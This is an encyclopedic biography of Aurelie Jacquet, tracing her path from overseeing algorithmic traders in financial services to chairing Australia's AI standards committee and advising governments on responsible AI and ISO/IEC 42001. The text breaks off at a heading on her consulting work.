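# Aurelie Jacquet: a career from financial-services law to AI standards

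## Legal training and work in financial services, to 2018

Aurelie Jacquet is a lawyer who has chaired Australia's national committee on artificial intelligence (AI) standards since December 2018. She came to that post from financial services, where one of her jobs was to oversee traders who used computer programs to buy and sell on the markets. By her own account, much of her approach to AI comes from that effort to keep automated systems under control.

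A standard is a document that sets out requirements or good practice agreed on by experts. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are international bodies whose members represent individual countries. Standards Australia's *The intelligence we didn’t know we needed* explains that the two handle information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1. A subcommittee of JTC 1, SC 42, writes the international standards on AI. Jacquet's committee, IT-043, is part of Standards Australia and forms the Australian position on SC 42's work.

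A firm's compliance function is the staff who check that its business follows the law and the firm's own rules. In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell on financial markets by following set rules. A simple program might buy a large block of shares in small parcels over a day, so that no single order pushes the price up.

### Education and legal practice

The fullest account of Jacquet's early career is an undated Standards Australia profile, *Aurelie Jacquet*. According to the profile, she holds graduate and postgraduate law degrees from France and Australia, and practised as a lawyer in financial services for "over 18 years". It does not match degrees to countries. It also gives no start or end date for the 18 years, so it is unclear whether the count stops at her move into AI. The figure is probably her own, because Standards Australia runs the committee she chairs and profiles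 of this kind usually rest on information from their subjects.

Other profiles add little about this period. Trend (2022), writing for Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, introduced Jacquet as a privacy expert and lawyer who speaks four languages. The Australian Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence & Ethics Committee Members* and a speaker profile from 6GWorld list only consulting and committee roles. None of these profiles names a university, an employer from before 2018 or a jurisdiction that admitted her to practise. Gradient Institute's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee inaugural members named* lists her as chief legal and data ethics officer at Innovations Accelerated, but it concerns a later government appointment and does not show when she joined the company.

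Jacquet has described the work in more detail than the profiles do. In 2026, as a guest on Technology & Security, a podcast hosted by Miah Hammond-Errey, she mentioned earlier work in litigation, international arbitration, compliance and privacy. She named no employers and gave no dates, so the order of the roles is unknown and some may have overlapped.

Jacquet recalled two cases from her work as a litigator. One required her to learn the rules of aviation, and the other how to construct a tower, apparently the Burj Al Arab in Dubai (the name is garbled in the machine-made transcript). She described a litigator's skill as becoming expert in an unfamiliar subject very quickly and asking the right questions about it. The job also included advising on the chances of winning. Neither case sounds like financial services. The litigation may fall outside the 18 years, or the clients may have been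 banks or insurers, but this isn't clear from the interview.

In international arbitration, the parties to a cross-border dispute agree to let a private arbitrator decide it instead of a court. Jacquet pointed out that they can choose both the forum and the law that governs the case. She drew on her arbitration experience to explain why she does not expect the world to adopt a single set of AI rules and instead looks for ways to connect different ones.

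The privacy role was in what she called the privacy function of a large organisation, where she had to work out how different privacy laws interact. She recalled that guidance from the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, called for four or five different explanations of how an organisation uses people's data, for different kinds of people. She found this very hard to put into practice. (Her mention of the ICO does not show that the organisation was British.) The work led her to dislike long privacy notices, which in her view help neither the customer nor the company.

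The compliance role is the one Jacquet connects directly with AI. In it, she oversaw algorithmic traders in capital markets, where companies and governments raise money by selling shares and bonds. The transcript is too garbled at this point to tell whether this was before, during or after the global financial crisis.

### How firms supervise trading algorithms

Jacquet describes the compliance work only briefly, but regulators have set out in detail what such supervision involves. One example is *Electronic trading* (2022), a guide from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which supervises the country's financial markets. It applies to "trading participants", the brokers and other firms that trade directly on Australia's share markets. ASIC issued the first version in November 2012 and revised it several times. No source connects Jacquet with these rules or shows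 in which country she oversaw traders, so the guide illustrates only the general practice.

Suppose that a broker wants to run a program that buys 100,000 shares over a day in small parcels.

The broker's policies should involve managers, risk and compliance staff and internal auditors in developing the program before it is approved for use. Testers then run it outside the live market, including under stress from very fast messages, high volumes and volatile prices. They record the test plan, the results and the defects they fixed. ASIC concedes that a test environment can rarely reproduce a real market, and asks for effort in proportion to the risk.

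The firm must also certify its automated order system, but not each program that feeds it. People with suitable qualifications and experience must sign statements that the required controls are in place and explain how they reached that view. The firm sends these statements to ASIC with its certification, and may not use the system on a market until ASIC confirms in writing that the certification meets the rules. ASIC refuses certifications with caveats. Certification does not relieve the firm of its other duties, and a material change to the controls requires a new review.

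**Limits.** Every order that the program generates must pass through automated filters before it reaches the market. A filter can do one of four things with an order:

- let it through;
- let it through but flag it for later analysis;
- hold it for an authorised trader to review;
- reject it.

The filters are meant to catch errors such as a volume typed into the price field, which might turn a routine purchase into an offer to pay an absurd price. Exchanges have their own filters, but a firm cannot rely on them to meet its obligations. The firm must also keep direct control over its filters. A client may adjust some settings within a range the firm defines, but only the firm can switch a filter on or off, and it must record every change.

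ASIC expects firms to monitor their orders in real time or close to it, because filters test orders against preset criteria and a series of orders can do harm even when each one looks acceptable. A human trader may be enough at low volumes, but the firm should consider automated surveillance when messages become too fast or too numerous for a person to follow.

One of the main warning signs is the order-to-trade ratio, which compares how often a program amends or cancels its orders with how often it completes a trade. If the program in the example sent 1,000 orders and bought almost nothing, the cause might be bad programming or an attempt to mislead other traders about demand. ASIC does not set a single threshold. A high ratio can be appropriate when news has made the market volatile, so someone has to judge the context. When a trader lets a doubtful order through and flags it for continued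 monitoring, a compliance officer or another qualified person must be available to consult during the trading day. The firm should check its reports of flagged orders at least daily and analyse past trading for patterns that the filters missed.

Jacquet considered this stage very important. She said on Technology & Security that a firm that does not monitor how its algorithm behaves can only try to work out afterwards what happened.

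A firm must be able to suspend automated trading immediately, either altogether or for one client, product or market. It can shut down the whole system with a kill switch, shut down only the part at fault, forcibly log a user out, or set a filter to zero so that nothing more gets through. It must also be able to cancel orders from a harmful series that have already reached the market. ASIC can also order a firm to stop. In urgent cases, ASIC gives notice by telephone or in person and sends the written direction afterwards, but expects the firm to consider stopping before it arrives.

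The markets Jacquet worked in had a "red button" for this purpose, though she prefers the term fail-safe. ASIC's examples are ways to halt trading, whereas the fail-safe Jacquet described is a way to take over from the algorithm and replace it with something safer. The broker in the example might hand the rest of the purchase to a human trader.

For every order, the firm must be able to show a regulator who placed it, whether a program generated the message, whether the trade was for a client or for the firm itself, and when each stage of processing took place. It must keep these records for seven years, which lets an investigator reconstruct a trade long after it happened.

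According to Jacquet, a firm that could not justify what its algorithm had done could expect questions from regulators. Trading programs also react to one another, and one can push up the price that another pays, but because trading is digital, an investigator can see which one moved first. However, Jacquet said that algorithmic traders would never hand over their underlying models, and that an exchange had once asked for them without success. This may help explain why supervisors of algorithmic trading rely so heavily on records of what a program did.

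### The financial crisis and the interest in early agreement

Jacquet says she left this field because of the regulatory reaction against it. Standards Australia reports that she witnessed the global financial crisis and the "regulatory backlash that ensued for algorithmic traders". She concluded that the industry should have developed internationally recognised good practice early, which could have encouraged responsible use of algorithms, separated good actors from bad and perhaps prevented the harshest regulation. Her argument seems to be that without an agreed benchmark, a careful firm cannot easily prove that it is careful, and a regulator under pressure will restrict everyone. Standards Australia describes her move from there to AI as "an easy leap".

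Her later account on Technology & Security differs in emphasis, giving the need for monitoring as the main lesson that carried over to AI. She also recalled that the hardest part of the period was teaching regulators very quickly what algorithmic trading was doing, a problem she said a British report had also identified. She remarked that detailed laws are difficult to change once in force, while financial regulators could update their guidance as the technology matured. This fits with her choice to work on standards, since a standard can give detailed guidance without being written into law.

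The two versions are compatible, but Jacquet gave the second many years after the events, and Standards Australia published the first when she was already chair of its committee. Neither identifies the regulators or rules involved in the backlash. In Australia, at least, the rules on trading algorithms were not an immediate response to the crisis. The TRADE, a trade publication, reported that new ASIC rules, which included kill switches, followed consultation going back to 2010 and were a response to the growth of automated trading and of "dark" trading, where orders are not visible to the wider market. ASIC's *Australian market structure* (2013) proposed further measures on high-frequency trading, extreme price movements and data for market surveillance. Jacquet may have meant another country's rules, or a general hardening of attitudes after the crisis.

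In August 2025, ASIC (2025) opened a new consultation on automated trading. According to Markets Media's *Australia to modernise trading system rules*, the proposals would extend the rules for trading systems to how firms develop, test, use and monitor trading algorithms.

No source gives the date Jacquet left financial services. She told Technology & Security that by 2018 she was already looking at incidents in which AI systems had caused problems of bias, reliability and intellectual property. That same year, she wrote the proposal for Australia to develop AI standards, according to O'Brien's *Debunking AI Myths with AI Visionary Aurélie Jacquet*.

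## The move into AI ethics and standards, 2018 to 2021

### The 2018 proposal and the new committee

Jacquet's first known post in AI was as chair of the national committee. According to Stevenson's *Debunking AI Myths with AI Visionary Aurélie Jacquet*, a profile published by the legal software company Relativity, she became chair through the proposal she wrote in 2018, and was pushing for good practice that would help organisations use AI correctly. The profile draws on an interview with Jacquet, so this is probably her own account.

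Standards Australia dates her appointment to December 2018. According to its discussion paper *Developing Standards for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the committee was formed in late 2018 "at the request of stakeholders". Jacquet's proposal may have been one of those requests, or the main one. The dates are so close that she was probably the committee's first chair.

Standards Australia has also said that its experts have worked on international AI standards since 2017, a year before the proposal. The history of SC 42 largely explains the earlier date. At a meeting in Vladivostok, Russia, in October 2017, JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42. IEC (2017) then asked its management board to ratify the decision and attached a form listing Australia among the 18 national members that had approved it. At its first meeting, in April 2018, SC 42 dealt with comments on the plan from ISO's board. The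 two boards then completed the ratification, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

Australia therefore had a say in setting up SC 42 before it had its own AI committee. Jacquet's proposal could well have given Australia's involvement a permanent committee, but it cannot have started that involvement. Australia was a member of SC 42 by June 2019, though the exact date it joined is unclear.

Jacquet chairs the Australian committee, not SC 42 itself. Wael William Diab of the United States became chair of SC 42 in 2017 and still held the post in November 2024.

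### How the committee works

IT-043 is a "mirror committee", a national group that follows the work of one international committee. Its members come from government, industry and universities, and an organisation usually nominates them to speak for a wider group. Geoff Clarke, for example, worked for Microsoft, but the Australian Information Industry Association had nominated him to represent the whole industry on several committees, including the one on AI (Standards Australia, 2020).

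In April 2022, SC 42 agreed to ballot its member countries on whether to start work on a standard for assessing the impact of AI systems. Once a project is approved, experts from those countries write drafts in a working group, and the national committees comment on them. A member of IT-043 who represents banks might find a draft requirement unworkable, while a university researcher finds it too weak. The committee has to settle such differences internally because Australia casts a single vote.

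ISO and IEC published the finished document in 2025 as ISO/IEC 42005. Australia adopted it word for word that September as AS ISO/IEC 42005, according to the catalogue entry in Intertek Inform's *Information technology* (2025). Each country decides separately whether to adopt an international standard, and it can change the text. Standards Australia's *Standards powering through* (2019) lists several international cabling standards that Australia adopted with modifications. Australian governments often refer to standards in legislation.

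When Standards Australia published its profile of Jacquet, 29 countries and about 200 experts were taking part in SC 42. Each country has one vote, so Australia's vote counts as much as China's or the United States'. Jacquet said she thought standards were one of the best places to develop international practice on AI because of this rule and ISO's record of reaching agreement on complex issues. But one vote in 29 does not decide much by itself, so a country of Australia's size has to do most of its persuading earlier, while the experts are still drafting.

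The chair of a mirror committee runs its discussions and tries to bring the members to an agreed position. Jacquet also told Technology and Security that she heads the Australian delegation to ISO, which means presenting that position abroad. She does not decide Australia's position or vote alone, and she cannot decide what SC 42 publishes or whether Australian law makes a standard compulsory. When a profile credits Jacquet with shaping an international standard, at least part of the credit belongs to the committee and to the experts who wrote the text.

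### The 2019 consultation and the 2020 roadmap

The committee was about six months old when Standards Australia opened a national consultation on AI. In its May 2018 budget, the federal government had announced a four-year AI package that included three reports. Data61, CSIRO's data and digital research arm, was to produce an ethics framework and a technology roadmap, and Standards Australia was to produce a roadmap for AI standards. Jacquet's proposal also dates from 2018, but it is unclear whether the proposal or the budget influenced the other.

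In its discussion paper of June 2019, Standards Australia noted that Australia imports much of its AI. If the country stayed out of the international work on standards, it would have to use those that other countries had written to suit themselves. Standards Australia wanted the country to help write standards as well as adopt them. It also argued that standards are easier to check than general ethical principles, which are hard for a firm to prove it has followed. One of its examples was a chatbot that helps recruiters screen job applicants, where a standard might set minimum requirements for how an employer governs the software.

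SC 42 had completed little work at that point. The discussion paper gives the number of standards in development as nine, but its table lists twelve projects. Their subjects included terminology, risk management, bias and the robustness of neural networks, and several were only proposals.

Standards Australia held round tables in six cities in June and July 2019 and took written comments until 31 July. It planned to complete the roadmap that September but did not release it until 12 March 2020. The announcement by Standards Australia (2020) gives no reason for the gap.

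Sadler reported in *An Aussie voice in AI standards* that the roadmap called on the federal government to bring more industries into the main AI working groups, pay more attention to privacy and security, and cooperate more closely with leading countries. Bushell-Embling (2020) highlighted the plan to align existing privacy standards with one another in *Standards Australia publishes AI roadmap*.

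The roadmap also proposed work on a management system standard for AI, which would cover how an organisation governs its AI as a whole. The international committee SC 42 had already set up an advisory group on the subject at its Tokyo meeting in October 2019, and in October 2020 it approved the project that became ISO/IEC 42001.

Jacquet chaired IT-043 throughout, but her part in the consultation and the roadmap is hard to establish. Adrian O'Connell, then acting chief executive of Standards Australia, signed the foreword to the discussion paper. The announcement of the roadmap quotes O'Connell and a Microsoft executive and does not mention her. Standards Australia's *AI* (2020), a first-person article about the launch, carries no personal name. Its writer led the expert panel at the event and thanked "the committee" for its work. The wording suggests that the writer was an employee of Standards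 Australia, so the article is not good evidence that Jacquet led the panel. It does show that IT-043 contributed to the roadmap.

By April 2020, SC 42 had also accepted Sydney as the host of a later meeting. The meeting was due in October 2022 but took place online because of the pandemic.

### Consulting, IEEE and European work

Jacquet took up consulting alongside her committee work. Standards Australia's profile describes her as a consultant on responsible AI to ASX 20 companies, the 20 largest on the Australian share market, but does not name her firm. The profile was probably written in 2022, because it dates her 2021 awards to "last year".

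The firm is Ethical AI Consulting, and its founding date is uncertain. The earliest dated mention among the available sources is in June 2022, when the Responsible AI Institute's *The Responsible AI Certification Program* (2022) gave it as her affiliation. Slides by Jacquet (2024), in *Implementing GenAI responsibly*, carry the name Ethical AI Consulting Pty Ltd, which shows that it is a private company. The date of registration would be on ASIC's public register, though she could have worked under the name before registering it. Gradient Institute's notice of her government appointment gives a different affiliation, Innovations Accelerated, so she may have begun consulting elsewhere. (Ethical AI Advisory, a partner of the 2021 Women in AI Awards, is a different firm.)

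Jacquet also worked with IEEE, an international association of engineers that writes its own standards. It draws on individual experts and companies, whereas countries vote on ISO standards. By 2019 IEEE had published several documents on the ethical design of AI, asking designers to respect human rights, improve wellbeing and make misuse traceable, among other things.

According to her 6GWorld profile, Jacquet is an expert for IEEE's ethics certification programme for autonomous and intelligent systems. She also leads a work stream called Dignity and Agency, part of an IEEE programme on digital inclusion, identity and trust. "Agency" here means people's ability to make their own choices. The profile does not describe any results, and because it is undated, this work may have begun after 2021.

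6GWorld also lists her as a member of the European AI Alliance, a forum that the European Commission set up in 2018 for public discussion of its AI policy. Anyone interested could join, and membership is not an official appointment. The Commission has a separate project to promote "human-centric" AI abroad, meaning AI that serves people and respects their rights, but neither 6GWorld nor Standards Australia mentions a role for Jacquet in it.

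### The certification programme for AI in lending

The best-documented of these side roles concerned software that helps banks decide who gets a loan. It began with a working group that the World Economic Forum, the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute and the non-profit AI Global set up to develop a certification programme for AI. The Responsible AI Institute's undated press release, *Independent Certification Working Group Launched for Advancing Responsible AI*, is probably from 2020, since it announces a first meeting on Wednesday 9 December and refers to COVID vaccines.

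AI Global, which became the Responsible AI Institute, ran the programme. It was a member of the World Economic Forum's Global AI Action Alliance, a network of more than 100 governments, companies, universities and civil society groups. The chief executive of IBM and the president of a philanthropic foundation co-chaired the alliance's steering committee, according to Finextra's *World Economic Forum launches global alliance for responsible AI*.

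Jacquet and Suraj Madnani of American Express co-chaired the institute's working group on lending and collections. Standards Australia calls her co-chair of the certification programme, which overstates her role. The institute's staff listed harms that automated lending might cause, then checked the list with the two co-chairs and other experts. One risk on the list was that an opaque system could make it harder for customers to notice mistakes in the size or price of their loan. A separate council reviewed the finished documents.

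**What the assessment covered.** The programme assessed one AI system at a time, not the whole bank. An assessor would put 89 questions about the system, ask for evidence, and score most of the answers 0, 1, 3 or 5. The questions fell under six headings:

- how the system operates, including its data;
- whether people can understand its decisions;
- who is accountable for it;
- consumer protection;
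- bias and fairness;
- robustness.

A system needed at least half the available points under every heading. Its total score then set the level: certified from 50%, silver from 60%, gold from 70% and platinum from 80%. A lending system with excellent scores elsewhere but only 45% for bias and fairness would get no certification. In principle, this stopped a bank from making up for discrimination with good documentation. Much still depended on the assessor's judgement of what counted as "good" or "excellent".

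In accredited certification, a certifier states that a system meets set requirements, and an accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. Under the plan, the institute would write the requirements and an outside auditor would apply them to a bank's system. The Standards Council of Canada, the national accreditation body, would approve the scheme and accredit the auditors. Accreditation bodies in the United States and Britain were to join in a later review.

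Standards Australia's description of the programme as the world's first accredited certification programme for AI was premature. The lending scheme was still under review in Canada in June 2022, and in April 2023 Cybersecurity Law Report's *First Independent Certification of Responsible AI Launches* reported that approval seemed likely by that summer.

By then, the Standards Council of Canada was running a pilot with ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta. Cybersecurity Law Report described it as a test of the bank's automated lending. The Responsible AI Institute's later account, *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*, describes a different system, which suggests topics for staff to discuss with customers. The institute is more likely to be right because it did the assessment.

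There is also some doubt about who acted as the certifier. The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC AI Accreditation Pilot Lessons Learned Report* (2024) names the accounting firm Ernst & Young, whereas the institute describes its own team scoring the bank's documents. The institute gave the system a provisional certification. ATB was a member of the institute and had won one of its awards in 2021, so the pilot is better evidence that the method could work in practice than that it was independent.

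None of these accounts reports that Canada later accredited the lending scheme or that any bank obtained a certificate for a lending system. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) announced that Canada had accredited an AI certifier in 2025, but for ISO/IEC 42001. That standard applies to an organisation's policies and controls, whereas the lending scheme examined a particular system.

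### Awards

Jacquet received four honours for 2021. The first was the AI in Law prize at the inaugural Women in AI Awards for Australia and New Zealand, held in Sydney on 26 March. Jewelrock's *Women in AI Awards ANZ* (2021), the organiser's announcement, identifies her as chair of IT-043 but does not explain why she won. Technology Decisions' *2021 Women in AI Award recipients announced* (2021) confirms the prize and the date.

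In 2021, Standards Australia gave her its Meritorious Contribution Award (International) for her work on international standards and her influence on them for Australia's benefit. Its *Previous Winners* list also names her under 2017, but that entry is a mistake. It repeats all of the 2021 winners under a stray heading, and the list has a different set of winners in the proper place for 2017. She was also not yet chair in 2017.

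The third award came from the Responsible AI Institute and went jointly to Jacquet and Madnani. In *2021 Responsible AI Awards Recognize Standout Global Leaders in Responsible AI*, the institute called it the Community Leader Award and said it was for their work as co-chairs of the lending group. Standards Australia calls the same prize the Responsible AI Institute Leadership Award, since the institute used "Leadership Award" for the whole set in *Announcing the 2021 RAII Leadership Award Winners*. Jacquet did committee work for both the institute and Standards Australia, which gave her one of the other awards.

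Women in AI Ethics, a non-profit, also named her among its 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics. Standards Australia reports the listing but does not give a specific reason for it.

Later personal awards are harder to confirm. Relativity called her an "AI Visionary", but it is unclear from its profile whether that was a prize or just a title for the interview. Hammond-Errey credited her with "countless awards" when introducing her on Technology & Security in 2026, but did not name any.

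## Research, government advice and international standards, 2022 to 2026

### Research at Data61

By November 2022, Jacquet had added a research post to her consulting and committee work. Trend listed her that month as Principal Research Consultant on Responsible AI at Data61. Responsible AI means turning principles such as fairness, safety and accountability into working controls on AI systems.

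The dates of the post are uncertain. A paper dated September 2023 still lists Data61 as her affiliation. A federal government notice from February 2024 leaves Data61 out of her biography but includes it in that of another expert, Toby Walsh. She may have left by then, but the biographies are only a line or two long.

CSIRO's *Principal Research Consultant in Responsible AI*, a job advertisement that closed on 5 February 2023, gives an idea of Jacquet's work. It does not name her, but she already had that title. The consultant would study AI standards, compliance with them and their use by small and medium-sized businesses, find funding for projects, and represent Data61 to universities, government and industry. CSIRO wanted someone with a degree in a field such as law or technology and experience in developing AI standards. It offered a 24-month contract, but this does not show how long Jacquet's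 own term was, because CSIRO may have been hiring a second consultant or renewing her post.

### The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue

At Data61, Jacquet helped write *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), a collection of practices for people who build, buy or manage AI systems. She is the last of its six authors, after Qinghua Lu, Liming Zhu, Xiwei Xu, Jon Whittle and Didar Zowghi. The six argued that the many published principles of AI ethics gave practitioners little beyond truisms, while technical research concentrated on algorithms and on the few principles that suit mathematical treatment, such as fairness. They wanted to fill this gap with "patterns", a software engineering term for reusable solutions to recurring problems.

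They found the patterns by reviewing academic papers and "grey" literature, which companies, governments and other practitioners publish outside journals. The search covered work up to 31 July 2022 and combined terms for AI, responsibility and solutions. Many of the responsibility terms came from Australia's eight AI ethics principles. For the grey literature, the team read only the first ten pages of Google results and followed up solutions mentioned there. It excluded anything that discussed only general principles or only algorithms.

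This left 205 academic items and 69 items of grey literature. The grey literature count understates the material because the team counted each company once, so 13 tools and solutions on Microsoft's website became a single item. For each pattern, the catalogue describes the problem, the solution, its benefits and drawbacks, and known uses. A known use shows that somebody has adopted a practice, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether it works.

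The catalogue has three groups of patterns. Governance patterns are rules and oversight for an industry, an organisation or a team. Process patterns concern the way developers work, and product patterns are features they build into the system. *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023) gives a total of 63 patterns, of which 24 are governance, 17 process and 22 product.

One governance pattern is the software bill of materials, in which the seller lists every component of an AI system. Each entry gives the component's version, its supplier and the other components it depends on, as well as who compiled the entry and when. A bank buying a system assembled from a dozen suppliers' parts can check the list before buying and search it whenever someone reports a security flaw. Without the list, the bank may not know that its system contains the flawed part. The drawback is that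 the list needs frequent updates, since AI systems keep changing. A related product pattern provides a registry to hold such lists.

The entries on standards and certification are closest to Jacquet's own field, and she probably contributed most there, though all six authors signed the whole paper. They include a warning that certification is usually complex, slow and expensive. They also describe a scheme in Malta as the world's first for certifying AI. Standards Australia made a similar claim for the lending programme Jacquet co-chaired, and the two claims are hard to reconcile unless the word "accredited" distinguishes them.

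### The AI at Scale think tank

In 2022, Jacquet also began leading the AI at Scale think tank, one of several expert groups that the National AI Centre set up to help Australian organisations use AI. "At scale" meant that an organisation had moved beyond experiments and was using AI in its daily business. Jacquet told Trend that every organisation experimenting with AI had part of the solution, and that the group would collect and share what those organisations had learned.

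She wanted its members to translate between professions. She said a lawyer, a data scientist and a designer would give very different answers if asked whether data can be biased or what is fair, so a company needs a common vocabulary before they can work on a system together. She also wanted the group to look abroad, because a system used in Australia may come from anywhere and may be trained on data collected anywhere. Trend's interview dates from the start of the project and describes plans. It is less clear how long the group lasted and what it produced.

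### Advice to the federal government

In February 2024, Jacquet joined a group of 12 experts advising the federal government on AI. The month before, Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science, had announced an interim response to a consultation on safe and responsible AI, and the group was to help with the next steps. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group*, the group first met on 2 February and would remain in place until 30 June.

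Eight of the 12 were professors, including the AI researcher Toby Walsh and Kimberlee Weatherall, who works on automated decision-making. The others were Jacquet; the barrister Angus Lang; Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property; and Bill Simpson-Young, who runs Gradient Institute, a non-profit that researches responsible AI. The department introduced Jacquet as chair of the national standards committee, an OECD expert on AI risks and an adviser on certification.

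The group's task was to advise the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on testing, transparency and accountability, including options for "guardrails" on AI in high-risk settings. Guardrails are requirements on those who develop or use a system, such as a duty to test it before putting it into service. Husic said the group would "steer the formation of mandatory guardrails", but its formal role was only advisory, and the department described it as temporary.

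The government published a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails in September 2024, after the group's term had ended. There is no record of how much of that paper came from the group, or how much of the group's advice came from Jacquet. On Technology & Security she spoke only about how the group worked. She suggested that officials usually hear from one expert at a time, whereas 12 people in one room could challenge each other in a friendly way and reach a conclusion much faster.

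None of these accounts records a law based on the guardrails. By late 2026, the government was preparing mandatory rules on a largely different subject, large data centres. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had announced a national framework for them in July, including a requirement that they put as much power into the grid as they use. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) adds that a new Office of AI would coordinate the government's wider AI policy. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a September consultation paper from the prime minister's department, asked for views on AI training and large data centres. The consultation also touched on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026).

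Telecompaper's *Australian government to introduce mandatory national standards for AI data centres* reports that Albanese wanted a single set of "Australian Standards for AI". These would be government requirements, but their name means they could be confused with the voluntary standards that Jacquet's committee works on. The announcements do not connect the new rules with her or with IT-043.

### The New South Wales committee

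Jacquet also advises the New South Wales government, but sources give her committee different names. Trend called it the NSW Government AI Committee in 2022, 6GWorld calls it the AI Advisory Committee, and the Australian Computer Society calls it the AI Assurance Committee. In 2026, Jacquet called it the AI Assessment Committee, according to the machine-generated transcript.

The most likely official name is NSW Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which Gradient Institute used when it announced the first members. The other versions may be loose descriptions, or the state may have renamed the committee when its work changed. Lu and colleagues noted that New South Wales required all its agencies that develop AI to go through an "AI Assurance Framework", a procedure for checking a project's risks. Judging only by the words "assurance" and "assessment" in the names, the committee may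 have come to review such projects as well as give general advice.

Jacquet still described herself as a member in 2026. She said the committee worked well because it brought together academics, people from industry and officials who deal with the problems every day.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of an organisation

Jacquet mentions ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 completed in 2023, more often than any other standard. Standards Australia's *Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the first international management system standard written specifically for AI. The standard covers the policies, roles and controls an organisation uses to run its AI.

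To follow the standard, an insurer that uses AI to sort claims, for example, first decides which of its activities and AI systems the management system will cover. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and make particular people responsible for carrying it out. Staff then assess the risks of the claims software, including its possible effects on customers. They choose controls for those risks, such as checks on the data or a way for customers to complain, and record their reasons. Once the software is in use, the insurer monitors it, audits its own procedures and corrects problems. It then repeats the cycle, because the standard calls for continual improvement.

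The standard does not set a minimum accuracy or a maximum level of bias for the claims software. If an outside body certifies the insurer, the certificate covers how the insurer manages its AI. This is easy to miss, and even the pattern catalogue called the draft a pathway to certifying "AI systems". An insurer that manages its AI well could still have a poor system, though it should find out sooner than one that manages it badly.

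Jacquet wants buyers of AI to use ISO/IEC 42001 the way they already use ISO 27001, the information security standard. Large buyers often ask suppliers whether they comply with ISO 27001 before signing a contract, which makes the voluntary standard hard to avoid in practice. She also wants ISO/IEC 42001 to build on the security, privacy and risk controls that firms already have. She said insurers were beginning to look at which frameworks help to manage AI risks, and might one day reward firms that follow them.

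### Adoption in Australia and Singapore

Australia has adopted the standard as AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023. Jacquet said in 2026 that Australia was "the first one that adopted" it, and that Singapore became interested after talks with the Australians. She said the two countries held a joint session in February 2025, where Singapore launched its own adoption.

Her account is the only evidence for this order of events. Standards Australia confirms the Australian adoption but does not give its date, and the "2023" in the title is the year of the international text. She may have meant the first country in the world or only the first of the two. The second reading is more modest and fits her story.

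It mattered to Jacquet that Australia and Singapore now shared a set of controls despite having different AI laws. She calls this building bridges. A company that sells AI in both countries could prepare much of the same evidence for customers in each, though it would still have to obey each country's laws.

She has also said that Australia "built and shaped" the standard. Standards Australia says more than 50 countries contributed to it. No source identifies a passage Jacquet wrote or an argument she won.

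### Delhi, Sydney and Korea

Standards Australia reported in December 2023 that Jacquet and Roland Terry-Lloyd, one of its managers, had represented it at the Delhi summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body through which governments cooperate on AI. Standards Australia's *Standards and Artificial Intelligence in the APEC Region* (2023) says Jacquet gave a talk on the main standards from SC 42 and how they could bring countries' AI rules closer together.

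The two also presented a forthcoming paper on how international standards could support the use of AI in the member economies of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Standards Australia described the paper as a joint publication with Jacquet and expected to release it in early 2024. Her part is easier to identify here than in most of the committee's work, because she presented the paper and was named as a partner in it.

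IT-043 won Standards Australia's Outstanding Committee Award for 2023. Jacquet had received an individual award two years earlier.

SC 42 met in Sydney in October 2025, three years later than first planned. Standards Australia's *ISO/IEC JTC1/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* lists it as the 16th plenary, a meeting of the whole subcommittee, on 20 to 24 October at the University of Technology Sydney.

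A few days before the meeting opened, Standards Australia (2025) said it expected more than 180 experts to attend. By then, SC 42 had published 39 standards and was working on another 45. The agenda included AI governance, data quality, transparency and functional safety (whether equipment stays safe when part of it fails).

Jacquet, as chair of the host country's committee, called the choice of Sydney "a testament to the leadership of our national committee". Standards Australia organised the event, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and two Sydney organisations sponsored it.

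Jacquet then attended an AI standards summit in Korea, which she dated to 5 December 2025. She said on Technology & Security that, while jet-lagged there, she had watched an Nvidia presentation on digital twins, which are detailed computer models of factories and other physical systems. She thought companies might one day use such models to test how AI systems interact before deploying them. She said the summit had produced many good announcements but did not list them or describe her own role.

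On the same podcast, she mentioned two newer international projects. One is a standard on managing incidents that involve AI. The other, still at an early stage, is about how people and AI systems work together, and how to assess the reliability of the person and the interaction as well as the machine.

### OECD and other expert roles

Jacquet has been an expert for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares and coordinates their policies, since at least 2022. According to Trend, she was in the OECD's working group on AI classification and risk. Classification means describing AI systems by features that matter for policy, so that a government can treat a system that recommends films differently from one that makes medical diagnoses.

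Jacquet has since helped with the OECD's work on AI incidents. She connected this work with her years supervising trading algorithms, because a program that automates a task also repeats its mistakes on a large scale. She did not say which OECD documents she worked on.

She had a similar role at the European Commission. According to Trend, the Commission appointed her as an expert in 2021 for its project to promote human-centric AI abroad. Jacquet recalled that she and her colleagues reported to the Commission on how AI policy was developing in different parts of the world.

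The Australian Computer Society, a professional body for people who work in computing, also lists Jacquet as a member of the advisory board of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and of the society's own AI ethics committee. The heading of the society's page gives her committee position as "Member", but the biography underneath lists her as co-chair.

Trend also listed her as a member in November 2022. The society's page dates from 2023 or later, since it mentions an honour that another member received in 2023, so Jacquet may have become co-chair after Trend's article and stepped back before someone updated the heading. The biography may also be wrong. 6GWorld also lists her on the editorial board of a Springer journal on AI and ethics. None of these profiles gives dates for the positions.

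### Consulting for AWS and Commonwealth Bank

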